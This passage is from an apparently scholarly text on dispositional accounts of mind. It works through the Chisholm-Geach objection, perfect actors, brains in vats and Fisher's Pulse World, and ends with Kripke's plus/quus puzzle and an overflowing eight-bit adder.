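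Here x₂ and x₃ stand for a desire to relieve the pain and a belief about how to do it, but the definition doesn't use the words "desire" or "belief". Schlosser argues that behaviourists can use the same method if they let the variables stand for the causal bases of dispositions to behave. These bases can interfere with each other in one person. For instance, a tired man is disposed to fall asleep, but the coffee he has drunk may keep him awake.

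This removes the circularity, but "tends to cause" leaves the conditions as unspecified as "apt to cause" did. In a super-super-spartan, x₁ never causes wincing. We could add a fourth state that prevents the wincing, but we would then have to say that x₁ tends to cause wincing when that state is absent, and explain why its absence is the condition that matters.

Schwitzgebel doesn't need Lewis's method, because he isn't trying to reduce the mental to anything else. He accepts Chisholm's point and thinks it is no objection to his account.

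Even a definition of belief that explicitly mentions desire can go wrong. R. B. Braithwaite proposed, roughly, that a man believes something if he acts in ways that will tend to satisfy his desires if it is true, and won't if it is false. Chisholm replied that some people have correctly believed that the water below Niagara Falls is deep, and have wanted to survive a trip over the falls, but have attempted it in ways that made survival unlikely. Stalnaker's definition avoids this problem because it depends on what would satisfy their desires if their other beliefs, such as that a barrel would protect them, were true too.

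### Actors and paralysed people

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* lists three standard objections to behaviourism, including the Chisholm-Geach objection and one about perfect actors. Someone who hides pain perfectly is in pain but isn't disposed to act like it, so that disposition isn't necessary for pain. It isn't sufficient either, because someone who fakes pain perfectly has the disposition without the pain. Block explains that this happens because different combinations of mental states can lead to the same behaviour. For example, a person may groan because they are in pain and have ordinary preferences, or because they have an overwhelming desire to seem in pain.

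The remaining objection is that paralysed people and brains in vats can be in pain without being disposed to groan. Unlike actors, they have no motive for keeping still. Block considers this objection less important than the others, and it shows only that the disposition isn't necessary for pain.

Block thinks that the three objections refute behaviourist accounts of belief, desire and pain, but he asks whether an account of intelligence could escape them. It defines intelligence as a disposition to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He develops it from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. As it stands, the definition wrongly excludes a clever woman who is paralysed and a clever man who finds it useful to seem stupid. So he replaces the word "disposition" with "capacity". To a first approximation,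 one describes a disposition with statements of this form:

*If input i occurs, the system produces output o.*

To describe a capacity, one also mentions an internal state *s*:

*If the system is in state s and input i occurs, it produces output o.*

In people, *s* would include suitable beliefs and desires and working sense organs and muscles, and would rule out curare, a paralysing poison, in the blood. In a machine it might only be that the fuses are intact. The paralysed woman and the man who plays stupid both have the capacity to respond sensibly, because they would do so if they were in the right internal state. (Block goes on to argue that even the capacity isn't enough for intelligence, since a machine could have it by looking up stored replies to every possible conversation.)

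Replacing dispositions with capacities is less useful for pain and belief than for intelligence. Nearly everyone has the capacity to groan, because they would groan if they wanted to, whether or not they were in pain. A woman who believes that her fridge is empty is capable of telling a guest that there is beer in it. Intelligence is different because, as Block says, it is hard to see how anyone could fake it perfectly without having it. For pain, we would have to restrict *s* to states in which people groan only when they are in pain, and so exclude any desire to deceive.

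Some attitudes require more than the capacity to act in a certain way. Schwitzgebel points out that someone can be capable of spending time smoothing over tensions in a marriage without having any tendency to do it. It would be odd to say that such a person values the marriage.

### What may change and what must stay the same

When we say that a paralysed woman would answer if she were able to, we imagine a change in her. Block shows in a footnote that not just any change counts. Surgeons could conceivably have given Jimmy Carter a womb, so he might have had the capacity to bear children, but he does not have it. A patient paralysed by curare already has the capacity to answer, and removing the drug would just let her use it.

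One might suggest that when we ask what a person would do, we can imagine changes to the nerves and muscles but must leave the brain as it is. This gives the right answer in some difficult cases. Suppose a surgeon operates on two patients, one given only curare and the other a general anaesthetic. Both lie still, and both would groan without the drug, but the first is awake and in pain while the second feels nothing. We can imagine the curare gone without changing what is happening in the brain, because it acts where nerves meet muscles, but we can't do this with the anaesthetic, which acts on the brain itself.

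But this rule doesn't work for belief. The anaesthetised patient still believes that Paris is in France, even though she would have to wake up to say so, and waking up would change her brain a great deal. Presumably her memory has to stay the same in this case, whereas for pain her current brain activity does. So what we hold fixed depends on the mental state we are asking about. Lewis's similar requirement, that a glass retain the basis of its fragility, has the same limitation, since we can apply it only if we have some idea of what the basis is.

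The change we imagine can also affect the state itself. Putnam says his convert may find that showing his pain makes it less intense. Removing the interference then acts as a mild fink, and if we judged his earlier pain by how loudly he groans now, we would underestimate it.

In some cases there is no lost ability to restore. Galen Strawson imagined weather watchers, creatures that have beliefs and desires about the weather but are constitutionally unable to act on them. Schwitzgebel treats this incapacity as an ordinary excuse for their not acting. But the woman with curare in her blood has muscles that will work when the drug wears off. If the weather watchers never had such muscles, asking what they would do if they could act is more like asking what Carter could do with a womb. An appeal to their inner reactions, such as disappointment when it rains, is more convincing. Schwitzgebel also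 makes this appeal, and says that without such inner dispositions we would have no reason to think they believed anything.

### Which failures are excused

Schwitzgebel explains how excuses work with the example of Joe, who believes that there is beer in his fridge but doesn't offer any to a thirsty guest. This doesn't count against his having the belief if he is stingy and has decided to hide the beer, if something outside him gets in the way, such as a bomb that would go off if he spoke, or if he has momentarily blacked out. But if Joe said he had no beer, and he wasn't lying, had understood the question and was under no outside pressure, it would be natural to conclude that he didn't realise the beer was there.

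Other failures are only partly excused. Joe may know that his fridge is full of Budweiser but not think that Budweiser is a kind of beer. Schwitzgebel thinks cases like this, along with distraction and poor reasoning, often make it vague whether the person has the belief.

He then looks for a principle behind these judgments. Perhaps a failure to fit the stereotype is excused when it is confined to a narrow range of circumstances. When Joe doesn't mention the beer because he is lying or afraid of the bomb, he may still be saying to himself that there is beer in the fridge, and he would be more forthcoming if the danger passed. When he sincerely denies having any beer, we expect him to depart from the stereotype in many other ways. For example, he won't go to the fridge when he wants a beer.

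Schwitzgebel doubts that this principle adds much. We make exceptions to a generalisation, he says, when we think it still holds well enough overall, so the principle only spells out what we were already doing. Applying it also takes judgment, because we have to estimate how widely the generalisation would fail and decide how much those failures matter. He thinks someone with a practised feel for the subject does this better than any set of explicit rules, and that we are unlikely to find a single principle that covers every excuse.

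Whether super-super-spartans' failure to show pain is contained depends on what we count. If we count only outward behaviour, it isn't contained, since it lasts all their lives and extends to everything they do. It looks contained only if we include their private thoughts, or the possible situations in which they give up their code. Permanent paralysis is similar. Schwitzgebel suggests that we can treat a general shutdown as a particular, narrow circumstance. That is reasonable for a blackout, but a lifelong paralysis is narrow only in comparison with other lives the person might have had.

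### Is the clause empty?

Without a rule for which failures are excused, adding "other things being equal" may make a claim about what Joe believes trivially true. Anyone could then defend any such claim by finding an excuse for whatever he does.

Schwitzgebel answers that useful generalisations nearly always have exceptions that nobody can list in full. Traffic on the Los Angeles freeways slows around five o'clock on weekdays, but not on holidays or after a freak snowstorm. Rivers erode the outside bank at a bend, unless the river is frozen, the bank is made of something that doesn't erode, or a powerful fan keeps the water away from it. Following the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright, he holds that even the best scientific theories rely on such exceptions. Exceptions don't lead us to call the claim about rivers empty, so they shouldn't lead us to call claims about dispositions empty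 either.

The comparison works as long as we can check the excuse separately. We can find out whether a river is frozen without looking at its banks, and we can expect erosion to resume after a thaw. Similarly, we can look for the bomb without asking Joe about beer. If he still sincerely denies having any after the bomb is gone, the bomb was not the explanation. Schwitzgebel rules out such excuses in his example of Andi by stipulating that nobody is holding a gun to her head or manipulating her brain, and that she doesn't think "three" means six. Her behaviour therefore counts against her believing that giraffes are born six feet tall.

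Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, offer a different explanation of why beliefs sometimes don't show in behaviour. They think beliefs are stored representations, which a person can fail to access. They discuss Ben, who reads an email saying that a bridge on his way to work is closed, tells his wife and starts planning another route. The next morning he is half asleep and sets off towards the bridge. On their view, he may still believe that the bridge is closed but fail to access that belief, and so take his usual route out of habit.

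This gives a possible cause for Ben's mistake, which an appeal to abnormal conditions does not. But we also need a reason to think he had the belief all along, and the obvious one is that he would have remembered the closure if someone had mentioned it. Moore and Botterill use evidence of this kind when they say that a man who can't recall an old friend's name still has it stored if he can find it with effort or pick it out of a list. So they too have to decide how much prompting to allow, since with enough hints he could work out a name he had never learned.

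An excuse is easy to test when we can remove it, as we can by waking Ben up or defusing Joe's bomb. We can't do this for a woman whose paralysis is permanent, but we can still make a good guess at what she would say, because other people with the same condition have recovered and told us what they were thinking and feeling. We have no such reports for weather watchers, because none have recovered.

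## The same brain connected to different bodies

To work out what a paralysed patient would say if she could speak, we leave her brain as it is and imagine that her nerves and muscles work. We don't ask which nerves and muscles, because she already has some. But someone could in principle connect her brain to another body, where the same brain activity might lead to quite different behaviour. Keeping her brain fixed would then not be enough to determine what she would do.

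### Edna and Paula

Fisher (2007), in *Why Nothing Mental is Just in the Head*, imagines a planet called Pulse World. It orbits a pulsar, a fast-spinning star whose sweeping beam of radiation hits the planet with a brief pulse 100 times a second. The pulses would wreck a human visitor's thinking and make her behave like a lunatic.

The Pulselings, who evolved on Pulse World, have brains much like ours in very different bodies. As long as the pulses keep coming, their brains control those bodies well enough for them to build motorways and study philosophy at university. A Pulseling on Earth would be as helpless as a human on Pulse World.

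Fisher imagines a moment between two pulses when everything in Edna's head is exactly like everything in Paula's. Paula, a typical Pulseling, is driving along a motorway. She sees the sign for her exit, is surprised that it has come so soon, and enjoys the wind in her tentacles. Edna, a human, is playing the saxophone to an audience on Earth and is afraid that it will squeak. Each would describe her own state of mind this way, and so would anyone who knew her.

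This is a problem for anyone who thinks that duplicate heads must have the same mental states. Edna and Paula seem to differ in their emotions and experiences as well as their beliefs, whereas the two men in the Twin Earth case have beliefs about different liquids but are otherwise mentally alike.

A dispositionalist can't explain the difference just by describing what each brain would do. Paula's brain would steer towards the exit if it had a Pulseling's body and regular pulses, but so would Edna's, because it is in exactly the same state. Likewise, either brain would play the next note if it had Edna's body and no pulses. If exact duplicates have the same dispositions, as Lewis held, then both brains have both dispositions. To conclude that only Paula believes her exit is coming up, we have to say that Paula's beliefs depend on what her brain would do in the setting with pulses, and Edna's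 on what hers would do in the setting without them.

### How a pulse can change what a brain does

Fisher first uses heads full of silicon circuitry to show that such a case is possible. The circuitry contains the pathways of two control systems, one for a human body and one for a Pulseling's. At many junctions, a radio receiver sends the current down one pathway if there is a regular pulse and down the other if there isn't. Two heads with this circuitry could be in the same state at one moment and go on to control different bodies.

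For ordinary brains, he starts with a single neuron that has two inputs. If it fires only when both inputs are active, it works as an AND gate. A pulse that stimulates the neuron slightly could make one active input enough, turning it into an OR gate. For example, if each active input contributes 1 and the neuron fires when the total reaches 2, a pulse that adds 1 lets the neuron fire with only one active input.

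| Active inputs | Total without pulse | Fires? | Total with pulse | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No | 1 | No |
| One | 1 | No | 2 | Yes |
| Both | 2 | Yes | 3 | Yes |

The pulse makes a difference only when exactly one input is active, but this could matter a great deal. Suppose the neuron makes Paula brake, and its inputs signal obstacles on the left and on the right. With the pulses, she brakes for an obstacle on either side, but without them she brakes only if there are obstacles on both sides. A stronger pulse that added 2 would make her brake all the time.

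Between pulses, this neuron is in the same state in both heads. If one input becomes active, the neuron stays silent in both. But the next pulse reaches Paula within a hundredth of a second, and her neuron fires if the input is still active.

To get from one neuron to a whole brain, Fisher relies on three presumptions:

1. Behaviour results from many fairly simple interactions between many elements in the head, such as neurons.
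2. For any simple way in which some of these elements might interact, there is a possible pulse that would make them interact in that way.
3. Possible pulses can be combined. If one pulse would make a certain neuron work as an AND gate, and another would make a different neuron work as an OR gate, then some possible pulse would do both.

Combining pulses is hardest to imagine when the two neurons are exactly alike, because it is unclear how one pulse could affect them differently. Fisher suggests that the pulse could set off a smaller pulse that starts at the front of the brain and changes in effect as it sweeps backwards. The effect on a neuron would then depend on where it is in the brain, so this would work even if Paula were turning somersaults.

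If all this is right, some possible pulse would let a brain like Edna's control a body like Paula's. Fisher claims only that this is logically possible. He accepts that under the laws of nature, any radiation strong enough to do it might destroy the neurons. His argument therefore refutes the view that duplicate heads must have the same mental states in every possible case, but someone could still hold that view about human heads under our own laws. It is harder to make the same reply to the silicon version, which needs nothing more exotic than radio receivers, though that version assumes that something with a silicon head can have a mind.

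### Are the pulses interference?

One might object that the pulses interfere with Paula's brain, so what she does doesn't result from real thinking. The pulses would then be like the membranes on PureWater, which we have to imagine removing before we ask what sugar is disposed to do.

Fisher replies that this makes the Pulselings' whole civilisation the product of a non-rational process. We could no longer distinguish a contented Pulseling from one in agony, or one with true beliefs from one with false beliefs. These distinctions would help us explain and predict what Pulselings do, just as they do with people.

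He also points out that human brains depend on outside conditions. Their neurons would behave very differently without oxygen-rich blood, fairly normal gravity and low enough radiation. It is hard to see why blood should count as support when pulses count as interference. Suppose we discovered that our sun emits pulses of some unknown kind, and that human thought has always depended on them. We would add the pulses to the known external causes of thinking and still believe that people have had rational thoughts.

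A defender of the objection could say that oxygen only keeps neurons working, whereas the pulses change how they respond to their inputs. But blood can also change how neurons respond. As Fisher notes, it normally has to be free of hallucinogens, which don't simply stop neurons from working. The sun example also still seems convincing if we add that the sun's pulses turn AND gates into OR gates.

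Whether something counts as interference depends on whose brain it is. Pulses would interfere with Edna's playing, but a shield that kept them out would interfere with Paula's driving. For PureWater, it seemed enough to ask what sugar would do when nothing interferes. We can't apply that test here until we know the right setting for each brain.

A better reply to Fisher is that the two heads are alike for less than a hundredth of a second. Someone who thinks an experience is a pattern of brain activity can say that the pattern takes longer than that, perhaps a tenth of a second. About ten pulses would hit Paula in that time and change how her neurons fire, so her head and Edna's would not be alike for long enough to share an experience. This reply doesn't work as well for beliefs. Paula believes the mathematics she learned at university even when she isn't thinking about it. Whatever stores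 that belief is in her head between pulses, and an exact copy of it is in Edna's, though Edna may never have studied mathematics. Fisher thinks the difference lies in their histories.

### A brain that formed by chance

Edna and Paula have bodies and pasts that we can appeal to. In *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?*, Pautz considers an isolated brain that has neither. It comes into existence by chance and for five minutes has the same activity as the brain of someone looking at a round tomato on a white background. It is only part of a brain, with no eyes and no nerves leading to muscles. It didn't evolve, and it belongs to no species.

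Internalists about experience think it would have the same experience as the person. Pautz concentrates on identity theorists, who hold that having a certain experience just is having a certain pattern of brain activity. He thinks there is strong evidence for some form of internalism. For instance, blue looks more like purple than like green, but blue surfaces reflect light, if anything, more like green surfaces than purple ones. Patterns of activity in V4, a visual area of the brain, match how similar the colours look much better than the reflected light does. Researchers have found similar matches for smell and taste.

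He then argues that internalism has a surprising consequence:

1. Suppose that internalism is true, so that the isolated brain has the tomato experience.
2. Anyone who has this experience has an experience as of something round, which matches the world only if something round is there.
3. The isolated brain therefore stands in a certain relation to roundness, which Pautz calls phenomenal representation. It has an experience that matches the world only if something has that property.
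4. No physical or functional relation between the isolated brain and roundness could be the same thing as this relation.
5. So if internalism is true, phenomenal representation is irreducible. In other words, it is not identical to any relation that we could build up from physical and functional ones.

The fourth step depends on what the brain would do if we connected it to something. Fred Dretske and Michael Tye hold that a state represents roundness if round things would cause it when the senses are working as they evolved to work. The isolated brain has no senses, but one might say that its state would track round things if it had eyes connected in the usual human way. With different connections, though, the same state would track triangles, and if someone connected the brain to a computer, the state might track patterns of bits.

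The same problem arises for behaviour. The brain would reach out as if to grasp something round if it were connected to a human body, but it might print digits on a screen if it were connected to a computer. Pautz says that nothing makes one of these connections the right one, because this brain has no history and belongs to no species.

We could stipulate that the normal human connections count. Pautz thinks this is absurdly chauvinistic, since what a pigeon's brain state represents would then depend on what such a state tracks in humans. We could just as well have chosen a population of brains attached to computers. He adds that if we all turned out to be brains in vats, there would be no normal humans to set the standard, so nobody would ever have had an experience as of something round.

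Another suggestion is that phenomenal representation is just a long list that pairs brain states with properties, such as one state with roundness and another with squareness. Pautz objects that creatures in other possible worlds could represent properties that are not on any list drawn up from actual creatures. Many lists also contain the same pairs for humans but different pairs for aliens. If phenomenal representation were one of these lists, nothing would determine which one we mean when we wonder what an alien perceives.

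The fourth step matters most for a dispositionalist about experience, because it shows that an isolated brain has far too many dispositions. She can accept this and deny that such a brain has any experience, as Dretske and Tye would. If she thinks the brain does have experience, she needs a rule for choosing between the connections, and she can't get one from the brain alone.

### Two ways for an internalist to respond

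Pautz suggests that internalists should accept that phenomenal representation is irreducible. To make this less mysterious, he describes the internal grounding view. One fact grounds another when the second holds because of the first, as when an apple is coloured because it is red. According to the internal grounding view, having the tomato experience is the same thing as having a certain pattern of brain activity, and this activity grounds the further fact that the brain represents roundness. This doesn't require a round object or depend on what the brain would do if it had a body.

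Pautz compares this to mass. An object has a certain mass by itself, and this grounds its relation to a number, its mass in grams. We can explain that relation by describing how people measure mass, but Pautz thinks we can't explain phenomenal representation in any similar way.

Pautz acknowledges that the view has drawbacks. It seems to need a separate, unexplained principle for every shape, connecting some pattern of brain activity with that shape. It also implies that some complicated physical states ground facts of this special kind while others, such as the states of a car engine, do not. Pautz replies that the view might look less arbitrary if neuroscientists found systematic connections that let them work out which shapes any given brain represents. He doesn't accept every part of the view, partly because he is sceptical about physicalism.

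If neuroscientists did find such a code, they would have done so by comparing people's brain activity with what those people saw and said, using brains connected to human eyes and mouths. To apply the code to the isolated brain, we would have to assume that it still holds without those connections. The discovery would make the internal grounding view tidier, but it couldn't show that the view is true of a brain that never had a body.

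David Papineau, an identity theorist, rejects the second step instead. According to Pautz, he denies that someone with the tomato experience must have an experience as of something round. On his view, the experience must have a certain "visual shape", which is an intrinsic feature of the experience, and so presumably of brain activity. This feature isn't roundness, and the isolated brain can have it without representing anything outside itself.

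Pautz objects that if Papineau is right, it is hard to see why we all agree that the isolated brain's experience fails to match its surroundings. Papineau could reply that we are imagining ourselves in its place. In us, that experience goes with round things, so we assume that the isolated brain is mistaken about something. This seems a reasonable answer. The brain's activity would then fix what the experience is like, and only what the experience is about would depend on the brain's connections. We would still have to choose connections to say what an isolated brain's experience is about, unless we said that it isn't about anything.

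### Does a brain need a body like ours?

Some philosophers think we shouldn't ask about brains without bodies at all. Alva Noë argues that perception is a skilled activity in which we use practical knowledge of how things will look as we move. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, quote his conclusion that to perceive like us, "you must have a body like ours". If he is right, connecting Edna's brain to Paula's body would change how she perceives the world as well as how she moves.

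Ned Block replied that Noë confuses what causes an experience with what constitutes it. A lit match can cause a fire without being part of it. Block thinks our bodies and movements similarly help to cause a brain state, but only that state constitutes the experience. If the same state arose in some other way, even in a brain that came together by chance, he thinks the experience would occur there too.

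Thompson and Cosmelli ask what a vat would have to do to keep a brain working normally. It would need fluid to protect the brain and carry away waste, and something like blood to bring oxygen and glucose. The supply would have to increase wherever neurons became more active. The brain produces much of its activity spontaneously, so nobody could plan the supply in advance. The vat would have to respond to the brain from moment to moment and be partly under its control.

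*Embodiment or Envatment?* (Cosmelli and Thompson 2010), an earlier and fuller version of their argument, describes how this works for glucose. The brain can raise blood sugar by making the adrenal glands release cortisol and adrenalin, while the pancreas releases less insulin. The hormones in turn affect the brain. A vat would need substitutes for all of these.

The equipment would also have to supply what the brain normally gets from the senses. Whenever the brain sent a command to move the eyes, the equipment would have to change the signals in every fibre of the optic nerve to match. Daniel Dennett pointed out that nobody could store all the responses in advance. Even if the brain had only ten possible eye movements and made three a second, there would be 10³⁰ possible sequences in ten seconds. Thompson and Cosmelli think the best solution, and probably the only one, is to give the brain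 real sense organs and limbs that it can control.

They conclude that an adequate vat would be a substitute body. They propose this as a null hypothesis, to be accepted until there is evidence against it. If they are right, a brain's activity can't stay the same without a body of some kind, so the story of a brain in a vat doesn't show that the body is inessential.

This is convincing about vats that someone might build, but the brain Block imagines forms by chance and needs to last only a moment. Thompson and Cosmelli doubt that such a brain would hold together long enough to experience anything. They also say it wouldn't be experiencing anything, just as a disembodied stomach wouldn't be digesting anything even if it went through the same internal states as one in a body. We already know that digestion involves food, but they are assuming that experience involves something besides the brain,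 which Block denies.

Their criticism of the evidence on Block's side is stronger. When researchers find that a pattern of brain activity goes with a certain experience, their subjects are already awake and have working bodies. The experiments show what makes a conscious person see a face rather than a house, but not that the pattern would be enough for an experience in a brain that had nothing else.

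Even if a brain needs a body, the question of which body remains open. According to Thompson and Cosmelli, a substitute body can be made of different materials, as long as it keeps itself going, lets the brain sense and act, and is organised enough like ours. A Pulseling's body also keeps itself going and moves around in the world. Noë's claim is more specific, since it implies that no one with Paula's body could perceive as humans do. But that claim is about perception, and it doesn't settle whether a brain in Paula's body could believe that seven is a prime number.

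### Moving a brain and rewiring it

*Some puzzles concerning relations between minds, brains, and bodies* (Grush 2016) develops a story of Dennett's in which surgeons remove a man's brain and keep it in a vat. They put a tiny radio transmitter or receiver on each side of every connection they cut, so that every signal still goes where it would have gone before. Grush calls this interfacing and compares it to the telephone, which lets people talk without being in the same room.

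Interfacing can also preserve the body's other influences on the brain. If the body gets hot, the equipment warms the vat, and if there is alcohol in the blood, the equipment releases alcohol around the brain. The man would walk, talk and catch a ball as he always had, and he might not believe that the surgeons had done anything.

Grush thinks that interfacing would preserve the man's mind as well as his behaviour. The brain and the body still affect each other in all the same ways, and the man's evolutionary history is unchanged. In a footnote, Grush replies to Cosmelli and Thompson that their arguments threaten only the idea of a brain that has lost contact with its body. This seems right. The physiology they cite shows how much the brain and the body exchange, but not that the exchange has to take place inside a skull.

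However, a brain's connections may still affect its mental states. Interfacing moves a brain without rewiring it, because every signal still goes to the same place. Suppose the surgeons mix up the links to a woman's arms, so that her left arm goes up whenever she tries to raise her right. This rewiring changes what she would do without changing her brain. Pautz's connections to triangles and computers are also rewiring, and so is connecting Edna's brain to Paula's body.

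Signals also have to arrive on time. Grush imagines a three-second delay in every signal from the brain to the body. A woman sees a football coming towards her and tries to duck, but her body doesn't move, and the ball hits her in the face. Three seconds too late, she ducks and covers her face with her hands.

Nobody would infer from this that she had wanted the ball to hit her. We excuse her failure to duck because we judge her by what she would have done without the delay. We would probably judge the woman with the mixed-up arms the same way, at least at first. But if someone had grown up with her arms connected that way and used them skilfully, it would be odd to say that her left arm went up because of a fault.

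In another of Grush's cases, one brain controls two identical bodies in identical surroundings, one on Earth and the other on Twin Earth. The brain sends the same commands to both bodies and receives signals from both. The bodies' situations match until a slice of bacon slips out of one body's hand but not the other's. Grush considers whether this is one person who sees two scenes on top of each other or two people who share a brain, and he finds that different theories of the mind imply different answers.

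We can make this case harder by rewiring one of the bodies, so that the same command might make one body reach for the bacon and the other push the plate away. Looking at how the brain is actually connected wouldn't help us decide whether the person wants the bacon, because the brain is connected in both ways at once.

### How much of the work can an interface do?

So far, we have taken for granted that whatever the body does is the brain's behaviour, but this depends on what the equipment connecting them does. Suppose that a brain can send four different signals and a body can make four different movements. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to match each signal with a different movement. Whichever we choose, the brain controls the body in the sense that a different signal would produce a different movement.

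But suppose the equipment includes a camera and a computer, and drives a car home without any input from the brain. The computer would then be keeping the car on the road. The basis of the driving is in the computer, just as, in Lewis's example, the basis of the disposition to hurt anyone who bothers the weakling Willie is in Willie's big brother.

To find out how much a brain contributes, we can ask whether the body would have done something else if the brain had sent different signals. Grush describes two identical brains that share a body. Both receive everything the body senses, and the body moves only if both send the same command. Each brain makes a difference, since the body would have stayed still if either one had sent no command. If only one were connected to the muscles, the other would still send exactly the right commands and seem to itself to be in control. But no movement would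 depend on it, so a brain doesn't contribute just because its signals match what the body does.

In Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain*, this kind of dependence gradually disappears. Scientists keep a young man's brain in a bath and stimulate it to give him pleasant experiences, until a drunk watchman accidentally splits it in half. They consider connecting the halves with wires or radio, but the signals would arrive slightly late, so they give each half a cartridge that plays the signals the other half would have sent. Over ten centuries, they keep dividing the brain until every neuron has its own bath, cartridge and attendant.

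When some people in the story doubt that the man is still having experiences, others answer that if they connected a mouth to the pieces of his brain, he would tell them about the fun he was having. This might be a good answer if wires or radio linked the pieces, because the pieces would still affect one another. With the cartridges, the mouth would give the expected report only because the scientists had already worked out what a whole brain would do. If one piece did something unexpected, the cartridges on the others would go on playing the same signals, so the report would be better evidence about the scientists' program than about the man.

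Dependence on the brain isn't enough either, because the brain might send only a single signal to start the car, and the computer might do all the steering. So we should also ask what would happen if the road had a bend in it. Would the brain receive different input and send different commands to turn the car, or would the computer turn it without the brain's help?

By this test, Paula is driving. The pulses are the same whatever is on the road, so a bend can affect her steering only through her senses and her brain. The pulses instead determine how her neurons respond. In the silicon version of the case, they contribute little, because both control systems are already in the head and the pulses only switch between them.

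With ordinary neurons, the pulses might have to do much more. Suppose a network has 300 neurons, and a pulse can make each one an AND gate or an OR gate. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible arrangements, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and the right pulse has to produce one that can drive a car. Most of the design might then be in the pulse. If we allow pulses this specific, and say that a brain has every belief it would act on under some pulse, then Edna's brain has an enormous number of beliefs that nobody would attribute to her. Fisher avoids this result by counting only the conditions that are normal for a creature, but someone who wants to rely on the brain alone can't do that.

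Requiring that the interface not process information itself would rule out ordinary bodies. Cosmelli and Thompson describe a model of how the sea slug *Aplysia* feeds. The slug's muscles respond slowly, and in ways that depend on what they did before, so the nervous system doesn't fully control them. The researchers who built the model concluded that the body's computing power can rival that of the nervous system. In another study, young ferrets heard sounds as if through adult ears. The results suggested that the way ferrets' brains represent the location of sounds changes as they grow up entirely because of changes outside the nervous system, such as in the ears.

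A more reasonable limit would allow an interface to do about as much as the creature's own body normally would. This works for a patient with an artificial arm, because we can compare the artificial arm with the one she lost. Pautz's isolated brain never had an arm, so we have nothing to compare its equipment with.

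## What a finite system would do beyond its limits

When we imagined connecting a brain to another body, we changed only the brain's surroundings. That isn't always enough. Suppose someone asks a woman to add two numbers with ten billion digits each. Writing out just one of them at a digit a second would take more than 300 years. Still, if she has learned to add, we would normally say that what she means by "plus" already determines the right answer. A dispositionalist who explains her meaning in terms of what she would say needs there to be an answer she would give, but no actual person could give one.

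### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke raised the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), as an argument that had struck him in reading Wittgenstein. Suppose the woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she says 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

*x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.*

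If the sceptic is right, 5 is the answer that fits what she has always meant. He accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what makes it true that her word stood for addition and not for quus, when every answer she has ever given fits both. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, he will accept any kind of fact about her as an answer, including facts about what goes on in her mind.

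Remembering a method doesn't help her. Perhaps she learned to add by putting two heaps of marbles together and counting the result. The sceptic can suggest that by "count" she meant "quount", an operation that gives the usual result only when both heaps are small.

A better reply, from dispositionalists, is that the woman was disposed to answer 125 long before anyone asked, whereas someone who meant quus would have been disposed to answer 5. On their view, to mean plus is to be disposed to give the sum of any two numbers when asked for it. This rules out quus, but the sceptic can choose another function that differs from addition only for much larger numbers.

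### Finitude and systematic error

One such function, skaddition, gives the sum of two numbers if they are small enough for us to have any disposition to add them, and 5 otherwise. It differs from addition only for numbers about which the woman isn't disposed to say anything, so everything she is disposed to say fits both functions. A complete list of her dispositions would therefore not settle which one she means.

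Error is a separate difficulty for a simple dispositional account, on which a person means whatever function his answers trace out. Suppose a man always answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. We would like to say that he means plus and gets these sums wrong, but on this account he means a function for which his answers are right. The same problem arises with slips that somebody is prone to make. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird (2007) give the example of a man who answers 456 to 189 + 277, instead of 466, because he forgot to carry the 1 from the units. If he was disposed to answer that way, the account implies that he meant a function whose value here is 456.

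Solving the problem of a limited lifespan need not solve the problem of error, and vice versa. A man who says that 6 + 5 is 10 might go on saying it if he lived for a thousand years, and a woman who never makes a mistake still can't finish a sum that would take her 300 years.

Kripke also objected that dispositions describe what people will say, not what they ought to say if they are following a rule. Handfield and Bird set aside the question of what justifies an answer, and treat the rest of this objection as another form of the problem of error. If we could say which of someone's answers were mistakes, we could also say which answers she ought to give.

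### A longer life and a bigger brain

We might try to deal with finitude by asking what the woman would say if she lived long enough and had a big enough brain. Kripke replies, in a passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that "we have no idea what the results of such experiments would be". Someone whose brain was stuffed with extra matter might go insane, or start to follow a rule like quus. This seems right, because there are many ways to add matter to a brain, and some of them would presumably produce a being that answers 5 to every large sum. We could pick out the ways that leave the woman adding only if we already knew that she adds.

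We could instead stipulate that the extra matter lets her carry out her intentions about large numbers. She would then give the sum if she intends to add, or say 5 if she intends to skadd. Kripke accepts that someone who means plus would give the sum under these conditions. He objects that this is true because of what she means, so it can't also explain what she means.

Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, gives another reason not to rely on what the woman would say with a bigger brain. A diamond cup would break when struck if someone first changed its structure to that of ordinary glass, but this doesn't show what the cup is like now. Similarly, what the woman would say with a bigger brain depends on a brain she doesn't have, while whether she means plus is supposed to be a fact about her as she is.

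Guardo then considers giving her a long life and unlimited paper and pencils, but no extra brain, so that her answers would come from the brain she has. However, if she has an incorrigible tendency to make certain mistakes, she would still make them on paper. The long life may also change her as much as the bigger brain would, since a body that could work on a sum for 300 years would have to be very different from a human one.

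### An adder with eight bits

The difficulty arises even in a simple machine with no psychology. Suppose an adder stores each number as eight binary digits, or bits, so it can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255. If someone enters 200 and 100, it returns 44. In binary, 11001000 (200) plus 01100100 (100) is 100101100 (300), which has nine bits. The adder cannot store the leftmost 1, which stands for 256, so it keeps only the other eight bits, 00101100, which stand for 44.

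We can say that the machine adds, and that it overflows when the sum is too big for it. Or we can say that it adds modulo 256, which means adding two numbers and then subtracting 256 if the result is 256 or more. A clock does something similar when it shows 3 five hours after 10. The answer 44 is an error under the first description but correct under the second.

The machine accepts 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs of numbers, and the two descriptions predict the same output for every pair. If the machine is an adder, it gets 32,640 of these pairs wrong, almost half, whereas it gets none wrong if it is a device for addition modulo 256.

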